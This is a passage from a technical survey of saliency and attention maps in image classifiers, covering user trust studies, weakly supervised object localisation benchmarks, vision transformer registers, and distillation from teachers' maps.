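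Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, did include a group with no explanation. They assigned 180 participants to nine groups. Five groups each saw one kind of saliency map, three saw other kinds of explanation, and one saw only the predictions of a network that recognises birds. Participants studied examples and then judged whether the network would classify further images correctly. The maps came from CAM, Grad-CAM, LIME, layer-wise relevance propagation and SmoothGrad, which the paper calls "attention" methods, so the study did not test attention weights.

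The study measured justified positive trust, which is the share of correctly classified images for which a participant expected a correct answer. It also measured justified negative trust, the share of misclassified images for which the participant expected a mistake. None of the groups with maps differed significantly from the group without explanations. TCAV did better than the maps, as did explanations that show which changes to a picture would alter the prediction. Participants rated the usefulness of the maps at 1.5 to 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 9, compared with 6.1 to 7.4 for the other explanations.

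Each group had about 20 people, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that maps have no effect, and Akula and Zhu don't report the trust scores readers would need to judge the size of any effect. They chose image classification because they assumed from earlier papers that the maps would be faithful there, but they didn't check this for their own network. The conclusion that such maps "cannot" explain is stronger than the experiment supports. The results do suggest that people with no background in computer vision may find an explanation in terms of recognisable concepts easier to use than a highlighted region.

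### More trust is not better judgement

*HIVE* (2021) presents a framework for testing visual explanations on people and reports studies with nearly 1,000 participants. The studies tested Grad-CAM and three networks with built-in visual explanations. The explanations increased participants' trust even when the prediction was wrong, and participants could not use them to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones.

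An invented example shows why these effects need to be measured separately. Suppose a classifier is right on 80 of 100 images. Without maps, users accept 70% of its right answers and 70% of its wrong ones. With maps, they accept 90% of each.

| | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 56 | 72 |
| Wrong answers rejected (of 20) | 6 | 2 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 62 | 74 |
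| Justified positive trust | 70% | 90% |
| Justified negative trust | 30% | 10% |

The number of correct decisions rises by 12, although users are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They agree more often with a classifier that is usually right, and they now miss 18 of its 20 mistakes instead of 14. If the test had contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, users would have made 50 correct decisions out of 100 in both conditions. Researchers can therefore find a benefit or none depending on how many mistakes they include in the test. Adding the two kinds of justified trust, as Akula and Zhu do, avoids this problem because the sum is 100% in both columns.

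*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects to the design of the HIVE studies. It argues that people are unreliable when giving fine-grained ratings of vague qualities, and that HIVE hid information used by some networks that classify a picture by comparing its parts with stored examples. The second objection does not apply to Grad-CAM, which has no stored examples, but the first could affect any rating.

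Expertise may also change the outcome. Akula and Zhu recruited from a pool of psychology students, and Adebayo and colleagues' participants judged dog breeds. A radiologist could recognise that a highlighted letter has no medical meaning, but might also recognise a wrong diagnosis without any map. These studies don't show which ability would matter more. The outcome may also depend on what clinicians want maps for. Chaszczewicz cites a survey in which clinicians described explainability as a way to justify their decisions. Clinicians who consult a map for this purpose, after making up their minds, are less likely to discover a mistake, especially if the map highlights the expected organ whether the diagnosis is right or wrong.

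### From a suspicion to a test

The successful cases and the discouraging experiments are compatible. Lapuschkin et al. and DeGrave et al. had images with a visible cue that stayed in one place and that they could edit, whereas most participants in the user studies had to give a verdict from the maps alone. The evidence supports using a map to form a hypothesis about a shortcut and then testing it by changing the input or the training data.

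Adebayo and colleagues (2022) define a score for such a test. For a cue and the class j that it is suspected of indicating,

score = P( f(x with the cue added) = j, given f(x) ≠ j ),

where f(x) is the predicted class and x is an image without the cue. If someone pastes the source tag onto 200 photographs that the classifier doesn't label "horse", and 180 of them become "horse", the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues count a network as relying on a cue if the score is above 0.85, and as sound if it is below 0.1 for every cue and class. Calculating the score requires no map once someone has thought of the cue.

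Removing the tag may not change the answer "horse" if other evidence in the picture, such as the hurdles of a riding competition, is enough. Adding the tag to a picture of a car avoids this problem because that picture would normally lack such evidence.

Changing the training data shows whether the cue led the network to learn something it otherwise would not have. In the tutorial, a network trained on X-rays without the square was right on 87.5% of unmarked test images, compared with 67% for the network trained with it. The two networks were trained for slightly different lengths of time, but the gap is large, and the marked data are the likely reason. *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar, 2021) proposes a method that identifies such patterns and then adds altered training images to reduce the model's reliance on them.

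Testing a classifier at another hospital is also useful, but DeGrave and colleagues warn that it can't replace these experiments, because the same shortcut may work there. A model may also rely on a shortcut even when its maps look normal. Lapuschkin and colleagues did not notice the aeroplane padding when they inspected maps by eye, and the methods that Adebayo and colleagues tried did not reliably reveal the blurred backgrounds.

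## Can the maps locate objects when training used only image labels?

A heatmap can be useful even if it doesn't explain the classifier's prediction, because its bright area may show where an object is. Naming the bird in a photograph takes less work than drawing a box around it, so researchers would like to train networks on names alone and still get boxes. They call this weakly supervised object localisation. For this purpose, a map is correct if it covers the bird, whether or not the classifier used the whole bird to name it.

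### From heatmap to box

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced class activation mapping (CAM) and turned its heatmaps into boxes in four steps:

1. Compute the heatmap for a class and enlarge it to the size of the photograph.
2. Keep the pixels that score above 20% of the maximum.
3. Find the largest connected group among them.
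4. Draw the smallest box that contains this group.

Researchers compare the result with a box drawn by a person, using intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area shared by both boxes / area covered by at least one of them.

A box usually counts as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5. Suppose the true box around a bird covers 100 pixels, and a predicted box of 40 pixels lies inside it. The boxes share 40 pixels and together cover 100, so the IoU is 0.4 and the prediction fails, even if every highlighted pixel is on the bird. A box of 180 pixels that contains the true box has an IoU of 100/180, or about 0.56, and passes, although 80 of its pixels lie outside the true box.

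Box accuracy is the share of images with a correct box. The pointing game is easier because it checks only whether the brightest pixel lies in the marked region. The 40-pixel map would pass. Many papers report a stricter figure that also requires the predicted class to be right, so a better classifier can raise it without any improvement in the maps.

The choice of threshold can affect the result as much as the map does. Suppose the map is scaled to a maximum of 1, and 40 of the bird's 100 pixels score 0.5 or more, the other 60 score 0.15 and the background scores 0.05. A threshold of 0.2 gives the box with an IoU of 0.4, while a threshold of 0.1 gives a perfect box. A new method that raised the 60 weaker pixels to 0.25 would turn the failure at the 0.2 threshold into a success, but lowering the threshold to 0.1 would do the same for the old map.

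### Why the head lights up

Zhou and colleagues' maps often marked only the most distinctive part of an object, such as the head of a hen or the plates of a barbell. This is likely because classifiers learn to tell classes apart, and a feature that raises every class's logit equally leaves the prediction unchanged. In a collection of bird photographs, feathers are little help in identifying the species because all birds have them, but a red crest may be enough.

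Training also has less effect once the network can recognize the class from one part of the object. With the usual loss, −log P, where P is the probability given to the correct class, the gradient on that class's logit has magnitude 1 − P. If a bird's crest alone brings P to 0.99, the magnitude is only 0.01, so training does little to teach the network about the tail.

Zhou and colleagues expected their network's design to reduce this problem. CAM networks average each feature map over the whole grid, so every part of the object that activates the map can raise the logit. In a network that uses only the maximum, a second part with a weaker activation has no effect on the logit. The averaging network localised objects only slightly better, with an error of 43.0% compared with 45.3% for the network that used the maximum.

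These figures are top-5 localisation errors on ImageNet. The network predicts five classes and a box for each, and an image counts as an error unless one of the five has both the right class and a correct box. The right class was missing from the five in 13.2% of images. In another 29.8%, the right class was among the five but its box was inadequate. Zhou and colleagues removed some late layers of GoogLeNet to get a heatmap of 14 by 14 cells instead of 7 by 7. The finer grid reduced the error from 49.3% to 43.0%, although classification became slightly worse.

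On the test images, the error was 42.9%. It fell to 37.1% when Zhou and colleagues drew one tight and one loose box for each of the two most probable classes, and a loose box for the third. The improvement fits the idea that many failures concerned the size of the box. The lower error was close to the 34.2% of AlexNet, an older network trained with boxes, but GoogLeNet trained with boxes reached 26.7%. They kept the new rule because it had helped on the validation set, so labelled boxes influenced even the 37.1% result.

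### Spreading the map

Later methods tried to make the heatmap cover the whole object, mostly by preventing the classifier from relying on its favourite part:

- Hide-and-seek removes randomly chosen squares from the training images.
- ACoL trains two classifiers side by side. It erases the region that one of them finds most important from the internal feature map, so the other has to learn from the rest.
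- ADL does something similar with a single classifier, dropping the strongest region in some training steps.
- SPG uses the network's own most and least confident regions as provisional labels for object and background.
- CutMix pastes a patch of one training image into another and mixes their labels.

If a square hides the crest in half of the pictures, the classifier has to learn some other sign of the species. Published results suggested that this worked well. Between 2016 and 2019, the share of images given both the right class and a correct box rose from 49.4% to 62.3% on CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, and from 43.6% to 48.7% on ImageNet.

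Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, found that much of this progress was illusory. The new methods had extra settings, such as how much to erase, and researchers had often chosen these settings by checking results on images with known boxes, in some cases the test images themselves. Papers also used different thresholds, which can change the score without changing the quality of the map.

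To compare the methods fairly, Choe and colleagues gave each one the same small set of images with known object locations, including ten per class for ImageNet and about five for CUB. They used these images to choose among 30 random combinations of settings for each method, network and dataset. For ImageNet and CUB, they scored the maps at the best-performing threshold. OpenImages has object outlines instead of boxes, so they measured how well its maps separate object pixels from background across all thresholds.

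The table gives averages over three network designs, in percent.

| Method | ImageNet | CUB | OpenImages | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 63.5 | 68.8 | 59.1 | 63.8 |
| Hide-and-seek | 63.4 | 70.7 | 57.8 | 64.0 |
| ACoL | 62.1 | 68.2 | 58.4 | 62.9 |
| SPG | 63.5 | 66.0 | 58.6 | 62.7 |
| ADL | 62.1 | 70.8 | 58.2 | 63.7 |
| CutMix | 63.8 | 68.4 | 59.5 | 63.9 |
| Trained on the few located images | 66.3 | 92.0 | 68.7 | 75.7 |
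| Blob in the centre of every image | 52.5 | 59.7 | 45.8 | 52.3 |

The best later method beat CAM by 0.2 points on average. A simple network trained on the few images with known object locations did much better than any of these methods, especially on CUB, the bird dataset. One or two such images per class were enough to beat CAM on CUB and OpenImages, but ImageNet required eight to ten. One image per species already provides 200 examples of birds, which helps to explain the result on CUB.

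The common protocol may have been unfair to some methods. All of them got the same number of training rounds, and ADL's score for one network on CUB, which also required the correct class, fell from the published 52.4% to 39.2%, a drop Choe and colleagues attribute to the shorter training. The few-shot network also had an advantage, because the first version of the study set aside no images with marked object locations for choosing its settings.

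A longer version, *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020), corrected this and changed the measures. It averaged box accuracy over IoU thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and added outlines for CUB. The earlier conclusion held. No later method beat CAM's mean of 64.5%, and the few-shot network reached 72.3%, though its lead was smaller than before.

The longer version also tested gradient-based saliency maps on OpenImages, after blurring them heavily to fill the gaps between bright pixels. CAM scored 60.5%, Integrated Gradients 57.5%, the plain gradient 54.8%, guided backpropagation 54.2% and SmoothGrad 44.4%, which was below the central blob's 46.7%. Guided backpropagation's maps barely depend on the late layers that choose the class, yet they locate objects almost as well as the plain gradient's, which is a reason not to treat localisation as a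 test of explanations.

### Can a classifier separate a duck from the water?

Choe and colleagues argue that image labels alone may not contain enough information to locate objects. Suppose 80% of the water patches in a dataset come from duck photographs, but only 50% of the patches with webbed feet do, because geese have them too. A perfect estimate of how strongly each patch indicates "duck" would then rank water above feet. Any threshold that includes the feet would also include the water, and a higher threshold could include the water but not the feet.

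This happens whenever some part of the background indicates the class more strongly than some part of the object. More photographs of ducks with visible feet would help, as would photographs of water without ducks. Choe and colleagues suspect that CUB is difficult for a similar reason. Every image contains a bird, so the classifier never has to learn what distinguishes a bird from its surroundings. With one common network, 66% of the randomly chosen settings did worse on CUB than the central blob.

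### Choosing a model without boxes

Choe and colleagues' protocol still uses boxes to select the trained network and the threshold. Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues object in *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024) that someone with only image labels can't do this. In their tests, a CAM network selected by classification accuracy had a box accuracy of 29.4% on CUB, compared with 70.4% for one selected by boxes. On ImageNet, the figures were 46.8% and 64.1%.

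The gap arises because localization and classification peak at different points in training. On CUB, box accuracy typically peaked early and then declined, while species classification continued to improve. The most accurate classifier was therefore a poor choice for drawing boxes. Further training may concentrate the evidence on fewer, more distinctive parts, though other changes in the network could also explain the decline.

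A heatmap can be brightest on the bird even when the box drawn from it is poor. In the same study, the brightest point of a fully trained classifier's CAM heatmap fell inside the true box in 98.0% of CUB test images and 89.0% of ImageNet ones. These figures and the box figures may come from differently trained networks, but the gap between them is large enough to suggest that the main difficulty is finding the object's extent.

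Murtaza and colleagues propose using automatically generated boxes to select networks and thresholds. With boxes from CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, CAM reached 68.0% on CUB and 63.9% on ImageNet, compared with 69.2% and 63.9% with human boxes. Boxes from a network that proposes regions likely to contain objects worked about as well, but that network was trained on boxes from other datasets, so this option still depends on labelled boxes.

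They also warn against relying on a single IoU threshold. On ImageNet, hide-and-seek had a lower box accuracy than CAM (63.8% against 64.1%) but a higher average IoU (58.5% against 57.9%), so the better method depended on the measure.

### The task in 2025 and 2026

Newer methods improve on CAM. In Murtaza and colleagues' comparison, a vision transformer called SAT, selected with human boxes, had a box accuracy of 92.1% on CUB and 70.1% on ImageNet. The CAM results above came from a convolutional network, so some of the improvement may be due to the network rather than the localisation method.

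Sabaghi and Oramas (2026), in *TriLite*, report localization accuracy of 98.5% on CUB and 77.9% on ImageNet when the class is known. They start from DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on 142 million images without class labels, and leave it unchanged. A small added layer divides each image patch among three maps: foreground, background and ambiguous. The ambiguous map is meant for noticeable things that are neither the target nor plain background.

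Training requires the average features of the foreground to indicate the correct class. For the background, it adds the penalty

−log(1 − P(correct class | background)),

which grows as the background features make the correct class more probable. If they give it a probability of 0.1, the penalty is 0.11, and at 0.9 it is 2.3. This pushes the less distinctive parts of the object into the foreground too, because leaving a recognisable tail in the background would be costly.

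Much of the success seems to come from the underlying transformer. With the same added layer, a transformer trained on ImageNet labels reached 71.7% on ImageNet and the original DINO reached 73.2%. TriLite is also far ahead of CAM, though by less than in Sabaghi and Oramas's table. They list CAM at 55.1% on CUB with a VGG network, but Choe and colleagues measured 71.1% for CAM on a VGG network at the best threshold.

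TriLite's figures also exceed those of the 2020 few-shot networks, but those networks started from much weaker features. A fair test would be to train a small layer on the same DINOv2 features with a few labelled boxes. Until someone does this, the new results don't show that labelling images is a better use of effort than drawing a few boxes.

Scoring with boxes can also penalise an accurate map. When a branch crosses in front of a bird, TriLite leaves the branch dark and splits the bird into pieces, so a box around the largest piece is too small. Drawing one box around all the pieces raised TriLite's accuracy on CUB by 0.7 points.

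*Region-CAM* (2025) still reports the older measure that combines class and box. Its results vary with the threshold, but it beats the three methods it is compared with at every threshold. *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance* (2026) uses Choe and colleagues' code and their revised box measure, so the common protocol remains in use.

### Attention maps without any labels

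DINO learned without class labels by matching its outputs for different views of the same photograph. Like many vision transformers, it has a class token, an extra vector that gathers information about the whole image. Researchers average the last layer's attention weights from this token to the image patches and display them as a heatmap. The heatmaps often follow the outlines of objects, although DINO was not trained to find them.

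These properties make it possible to look for objects without using any labels. The LOST method starts from a seed patch and adds patches with similar internal vectors. On PASCAL VOC 2007, it drew a correct box in 61.9% of images with DINO but only 35.3% with DINOv2, which is otherwise the stronger model. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, traced the problem to a few patches, often in plain background, that had high values in DINOv2's attention maps.

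About 2% of DINOv2's patches had output vectors roughly ten times as long as the others. These patches tended to look much like their neighbours, so the model could discard their local content without losing much information. Darcet and colleagues trained simple linear models on single patch vectors to find out what the long ones contained. The linear models identified a patch's position 22.8% of the time from a long vector, compared with 41.7% from an ordinary one. But they classified types of aircraft with 79.1% accuracy from a long vector, compared with 17.1% from an ordinary one. DINOv2 had apparently reused these background positions to store information about the whole image.

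A bright patch of sky in such a map is therefore weak evidence that the sky mattered. The heatmap correctly shows where the class token attended, but the vector at that position may describe something elsewhere in the input, as with the hidden states of an LSTM.

Darcet and colleagues added extra tokens, called registers, that belong to no part of the image and that the model can use for storage. When models were trained with registers, the long patch vectors disappeared and the maps became smoother. LOST's score with DINOv2 rose from 35.3% to 55.4%, still below its score with the original DINO. The score rose from 11.7% to 27.1% with DeiT-III, a transformer trained on class labels, but fell slightly, from 38.8% to 37.1%, with OpenCLIP, which was trained on images and captions. The vectors that LOST used in OpenCLIP were already free of the artefacts before registers were added.

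Retraining may not be necessary. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) adds a register to an already trained model and reports a gain of about 21 points for DINOv2, which brings it within about two points of a model trained with registers. For OpenCLIP, the added register again made little difference.

In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated the original experiments on more models. They confirmed several of the claims but found that some don't hold in general. Smaller models had long vectors too, so size alone doesn't explain them. In one version of DINOv2, the patches that dominated the attention map did not have unusually long vectors. A map of vector lengths can therefore look clean when the attention map does not, so both need to be checked.

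Registers make the heatmap better at showing objects, but they don't necessarily make it a more complete account of the model. The stored information moves to the registers, which don't correspond to any part of the image. If the class token attends to them, a heatmap over the patches leaves out that part of its attention.

### Covering the object or explaining the class

Suppose a classifier recognises a bird by its head alone. A map that marks only the head is faithful, but in the earlier example it would get an IoU of 0.4 and fail. Expanding the map to cover the whole bird would let it pass but make it a worse explanation, because most of the highlighted pixels had no effect on the prediction.

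In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, a photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" marks the round upper part and the map for "palace" marks the flat part below. If both maps covered the whole building, they might produce better boxes, but they would no longer show the difference between the two classes.

Hiding parts of the training images changes the classifier as well as its maps. If the classifier learns to use the bird's body, a map that covers the body can be both well placed and faithful. Deleting the body from new photographs would show whether the classifier uses it.

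No such test can show that a map explains the prediction if a separate part of the network produces the map. TriLite predicts the class from the class token and draws the map from the patches, using the added layer. Both use the same transformer, but Sabaghi and Oramas deliberately separated the two tasks to get better boxes. Deleting the layer that draws the map would not change the class prediction. A precise outline of a bird from this system therefore shows where the bird is, but not which parts of it determined the predicted species.

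### Tumours and other findings

In medicine, experts' outlines of lesions make localisation easy to measure, and a map that highlights the lesion is reassuring. Arun and colleagues (2021) and Saporta and colleagues (2022) compared saliency maps with these kinds of outlines. According to Akter and colleagues, the earlier medical studies showed large differences between methods and limited agreement between the maps and the marked disease.

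In their own brain MRI study, they tried to improve Grad-CAM heatmaps without using the outlines in training. They added a training term that makes the heatmap of a flipped or cropped scan more similar to the original heatmap, flipped or cropped the same way, than to the heatmaps of other scans. The pointing game score rose from 27.24% to 36.02%, without a matching gain on the removal measures. Even with this term, the brightest pixel missed the tumour in almost two thirds of scans.

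The added term does not refer to tumours. A heatmap that always marked the same spot on the skull, and moved with it when the scan was flipped, would also satisfy the term. Akter and colleagues did not measure whether the training made the heatmaps more consistent, which was its direct aim.

The gap between classification and localisation was widest for pituitary tumours. Without the added term, the network classified 94.9% of these scans correctly, but the heatmap's brightest pixel fell on the tumour in only 7.1% of them, and the tumour received 3.2% of the heatmap's total score. With the term, the last two figures rose to 12.7% and 5.1%. An even heatmap would give the tumour a share of the score equal to its share of the image area, so the 3.2% and 5.1% would be easier to interpret alongside the tumours' sizes.

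A heatmap that highlights healthy tissue might still correctly show what the network used, because earlier work on this dataset showed that the type of tumour can be predicted from information outside the tumour, including the anatomy and the way the slices were chosen. If the hospital wants to find tumours, training a network on some of the experts' outlines would be more direct, as the results of Choe and colleagues suggest for photographs.

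The removal scores don't show what the network used to identify pituitary tumours. Deleting the highest-ranked pixels gave a very low area under the curve, 0.07, which suggests that the heatmap had found the decisive evidence, but restoring them gave only 0.43, compared with 0.96 for meningiomas, another type of tumour. The network may give "pituitary" a low probability whenever much of a scan is missing, whichever pixels are gone. Deleting pixels in random order, as Poolpol and colleagues did for breast MRI, would help distinguish these possibilities.

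## Can one network learn from another network's maps?

A map that locates objects need not explain a prediction, and neither need a map that helps to train another network. Such training usually builds on distillation, in which a small network (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger, already trained one (the teacher). The teacher's probabilities carry more information than a label, because they also show which wrong classes came close. To make the small probabilities count for more, researchers divide the logits by a temperature τ before the softmax. Logits of 4, 2 and 0 normally become 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, but with τ = 4 they become 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The student then minimises

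−τ² Σ_c P_teacher(c; τ) · log P_student(c; τ).

*Good Teachers Explain* (Parchami-Araghi, Böhle and colleagues, 2024) points out that a student can become as accurate as its teacher without learning the same function. Two networks that are each right on 80% of images may agree on only 60%. This is one reason to train the student on the teacher's maps as well as its outputs.

### Activation maps

Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016), in *Paying More Attention to Attention*, proposed a method for convolutional networks that they called attention transfer. They take the feature maps Aᵏ of one layer and add up the squared activations at each position:

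Q(i, j) = Σₖ (Aᵏᵢⱼ)².

They then divide each map by its length and add a penalty to the student's usual training loss:

(β/2) · Σ ‖ Q_student/‖Q_student‖ − Q_teacher/‖Q_teacher‖ ‖,

where the sum runs over the pairs of layers they compare and β sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a layer of the teacher has two channels, with activations (3, 4) at one position and (0, 1) at another. The sums of squares are 25 and 1, which normalise to about (0.999, 0.040). A student with equal activity at both positions has the map (0.707, 0.707), which is a distance of 0.73 from the teacher's. A student with activations (5, 0) and (1, 0) has the same map as the teacher, so the distance is zero, although it uses different channels. The penalty therefore constrains where the student's activity is strong but not which features it detects there.

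These activation attention maps differ from attention weights because no softmax produces them and the network doesn't use them to average anything. They are also the same for every class. Zagoruyko and Komodakis assume that a strong activation indicates importance, but even a strong activation has no effect on the prediction if later layers discard it.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with several residual networks and with Network-in-Network (NIN), another convolutional design. The table gives error rates in percent, each the median of five runs, and the size of each network in millions of parameters (M).

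| Student | Teacher | Student alone | With activation maps | With distillation | With both | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIN, 0.2M | NIN, 1M | 9.38 | 8.93 | 8.55 | 8.33 | 7.28 |
| 16 layers, 0.2M | 16 layers, 0.7M | 8.77 | 7.93 | 7.41 | 7.51 | 6.31 |
| 16 layers, 0.2M | 40 layers, 0.6M | 8.77 | 8.25 | 8.39 | 8.01 | 6.58 |
| 16 layers, 0.7M | 40 layers, 2.2M | 6.31 | 5.85 | 6.08 | 5.71 | 5.23 |

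The maps helped every student, and in three of the four pairs they also improved on distillation alone. Matching the full activations instead of the maps helped less. The definition of the map hardly mattered. For the second pair, adding up absolute values, squares or fourth powers gave error rates between 7.93% and 8.09%.

Learning from ResNet-34's activation maps lowered ResNet-18's error on ImageNet from 30.4% to 29.3%, compared with 26.1% for ResNet-34, the teacher. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues later used the method with a different training schedule and found no gain on the full dataset (69.7% accuracy with the maps and 69.8% without). With only 50 training images per class, the maps raised accuracy from 23.3% to 38.3%, but ordinary distillation, which trains on the teacher's outputs, reached 49.8%. The maps seem most useful when training images are scarce, and even then the teacher's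 outputs can help more.

### Input gradients

Zagoruyko and Komodakis also trained a small student to match the teacher's gradient with respect to the input, and its error on CIFAR-10 fell from 13.5% to 12.1%. But penalising large gradients, without a teacher, lowered it to 12.5%. Another penalty without a teacher, which encourages the gradient map of a mirrored picture to match the mirrored map of the original, lowered it to 11.8%. These are single runs, so small differences mean little, but they show that a penalty on a student's map can improve the student even if the penalty contains no information from a teacher.

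Srinivas and Fleuret (2018), in *Knowledge Transfer with Jacobian Matching*, explain what a teacher's gradient can add. Let T and S be the outputs of teacher and student, and let ξ be random noise with standard deviation σ. For small σ,

E[(T(x + ξ) − S(x + ξ))²] ≈ (T(x) − S(x))² + σ² · ‖∇T(x) − ∇S(x)‖².

Matching outputs and gradients at one image is therefore roughly the same as matching outputs on many slightly noisy copies of it. The formula omits a second-derivative term. This term is zero where both networks are linear, and ReLU networks are linear within small regions.

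For example, take T(x) = x² and S(x) = x at x = 1. Both outputs are 1, so the error under ordinary distillation is zero. The slopes are 2 and 1, so with σ = 0.1 the formula gives a penalty of 0.01. The exact average error on noisy inputs is 0.0103.

Srinivas and Fleuret trained a 9-layer teacher on all of CIFAR-100 and a 4-layer student on parts of it. To save computation, they matched the gradient of only one output. Accuracy in percent was:

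| Training images per class | 1 | 5 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 500 (all) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 5.69 | 13.9 | 20.03 | 37.6 | 44.92 | 54.28 |
| Labels and teacher's outputs | 12.13 | 26.97 | 33.92 | 46.47 | 50.92 | 56.65 |
| Labels, outputs and gradients | 13.78 | 33.39 | 39.55 | 49.49 | 52.43 | 54.57 |

Matching gradients raised the student's accuracy by over six points with five images per class, but lowered it by two with the full dataset of 500 per class. This fits the noise interpretation. A few outputs leave the teacher's function largely undetermined, so gradients help to supply the missing information. With the full dataset, less information is missing, and a small student may not be able to match both outputs and gradients.

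What helps the student here is the teacher's sensitivity near each image, not how much each pixel contributed to the prediction.

### Grad-CAM maps

Ordinary distillation already makes students' heatmaps more like the teacher's. *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (2022) compared Grad-CAM heatmaps for 5,000 random test images and found that distilled students' heatmaps resembled the teacher's more often than independently trained students' heatmaps did. This held for all three distillation techniques, to varying degrees.

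A student network can also be trained directly to match its teacher's maps. *Grad-CAM++* (2017), which introduces a variant of Grad-CAM, reports a student error of 5.56 when distillation also matched the variant's maps and 5.8 when it matched ordinary Grad-CAM maps. The paper takes this as evidence that the variant explains better, but such a small gap could have other causes. For example, the variant's maps could be smoother and therefore easier to learn from.

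Parchami-Araghi and colleagues add this term to the distillation loss:

λ · (1 − cos(E_teacher, E_student)),

where E is the Grad-CAM heatmap for the class the teacher predicts, cos is the cosine similarity and λ sets the weight of the term. With 50 ImageNet images per class, it raised a ResNet-18 student's accuracy from 49.8% to 54.9%, and its agreement with the teacher from 55.5% to 61.7%. On the full dataset, accuracy stayed at 71.8% and agreement rose only from 81.2% to 81.6%.

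Their most informative experiment tests whether the student relies on the same features as the teacher. It uses Waterbirds-100, a dataset in which the training photographs show waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. Earlier researchers had guided the teacher to use the bird instead of the background. The students trained on the biased photographs, and the test swapped the backgrounds. Results in percent were:

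| Student network | Accuracy, distillation only | Accuracy, with Grad-CAM | Agreement, distillation only | Agreement, with Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 20.5 | 32.2 | 55.5 | 64.4 |
| EfficientNet | 27.5 | 37.8 | 59.0 | 68.7 |
| MobileNet | 22.3 | 36.0 | 57.0 | 68.2 |
| ShuffleNet | 23.1 | 37.0 | 57.1 | 68.6 |

Matching the heatmaps changed the students' behaviour as well as their maps, but the change was far from complete. Every student scored below the 50% that guessing between two classes would give, so they evidently still relied on the background much of the time. The teacher had this problem too. ConvNeXt was right on 20.5% of the images and agreed with the teacher on 55.5%, so the two must have been wrong together on at least 35%.

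A map can help training even when it isn't the correct map for the input. Training usually crops and flips each photograph in many ways, and making a new map each time takes a lot of computation. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues therefore computed the teacher's outputs and maps once and cropped each map along with its photograph. The cropped map might look quite different from the one the teacher would produce for the cropped picture. They tested this on B-cos networks, which are designed to provide their own kind of heatmap. With 50 images per class, the reused maps raised accuracy from 33.4% to 38.7%. Recomputing everything for each crop gave a larger gain, from 37.3% to 45.4%.

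### Attention weights

A student transformer can also learn from its teacher's attention weights. Li, Tian and colleagues (2024) tried two ways of doing this in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers*. In attention copy, the teacher runs alongside the student, which uses the teacher's attention weights in place of its own. In attention distillation, the student computes its own attention weights, and the training loss includes the cross-entropy between these and the teacher's, summed over heads and layers. After training, the student can run without the teacher.

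Their teacher was a large vision transformer that had learned without labels, by reconstructing hidden patches of ImageNet photographs. The students started from random parameters and learned to classify ImageNet:

- training without a teacher gave an accuracy of 83.0%
- attention copy gave 85.1%
- attention distillation gave 85.7%
- starting from all of the teacher's parameters and training further, which is the usual practice, also gave 85.7%.

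As a control, Li and colleagues used a teacher with random parameters. Accuracy fell to 72.7% with copying and 76.3% with distillation, so the benefit depended on what the teacher had learned. The student's internal vectors differed from those of the usual further-trained network about as much as the vectors of a network trained without a teacher did, so the student hadn't simply reconstructed the teacher. Averaging the predictions of the distilled student and the further-trained network raised accuracy to 86.3%.

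This is good evidence that learned attention weights matter for training, but the large transformer computes about 10 million of them per image, far more than any heatmap shows. The exact weights weren't essential either. A student that copied only the teacher's queries, and learned what to compare them with, scored 85.6%, higher than one that copied the weights.

Attention distillation worked less well when the teacher had learned from different images than the student. On iNaturalist 2017, a collection of plant and animal photographs, it reached 69.3% accuracy, compared with 75.9% for training the whole teacher further and 49.7% for training without a teacher.

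Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers*, tested 20 teachers from 11 families of vision transformers. Seven families helped the student. The other four, which include DINOv2 and the image-and-text model CLIP, made it worse than training without a teacher, by up to 5.1 percentage points. Each of these four has extra components for rescaling, normalisation or positional information that the standard student lacks. When Qin and colleagues added the teacher's components to the student, with random starting values, all four families helped. Without a teacher, the components didn't help, and for the small DINOv2 design they lowered accuracy from 63.1% to 60.1%.

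The copying experiments are less clear because Qin and colleagues describe them in two ways. They first write that they copy the parameters that produce the attention weights, and later that the student's maps are the teacher's by construction. If they copied only the parameters, the student would apply them to its own vectors and get different maps. The distillation experiments don't have this ambiguity, and they show the same split between families.

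Teachers whose maps located objects well did not always help their students, so choosing a teacher by its heatmaps could easily lead to a bad choice. Qin and colleagues scored the teachers' maps with the revised box measure of Choe and colleagues. DeiT, which helped its students, scored 51.6%, while DINOv2 and CLIP, which harmed theirs, scored 69.8% and 68.9%. Making transfer work had no consistent effect on the students' own scores, which rose from 76.1% to 83.7% for students of DINOv2 but fell from 68.2% to 51.6% for students of BEiTv2, another of the four families.

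### Scoring an explanation by how well it teaches

If faithful maps tended to teach better, a student's progress could serve as a test of explanations. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, propose such a test for text. The student learns from the teacher's predictions on a set of examples, with or without highlights that mark the words an explanation method ranks highest. Afterwards it has to predict the teacher's output on new texts without highlights. The score of a method is the gain in

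simulation accuracy = share of new texts on which student and teacher give the same label.

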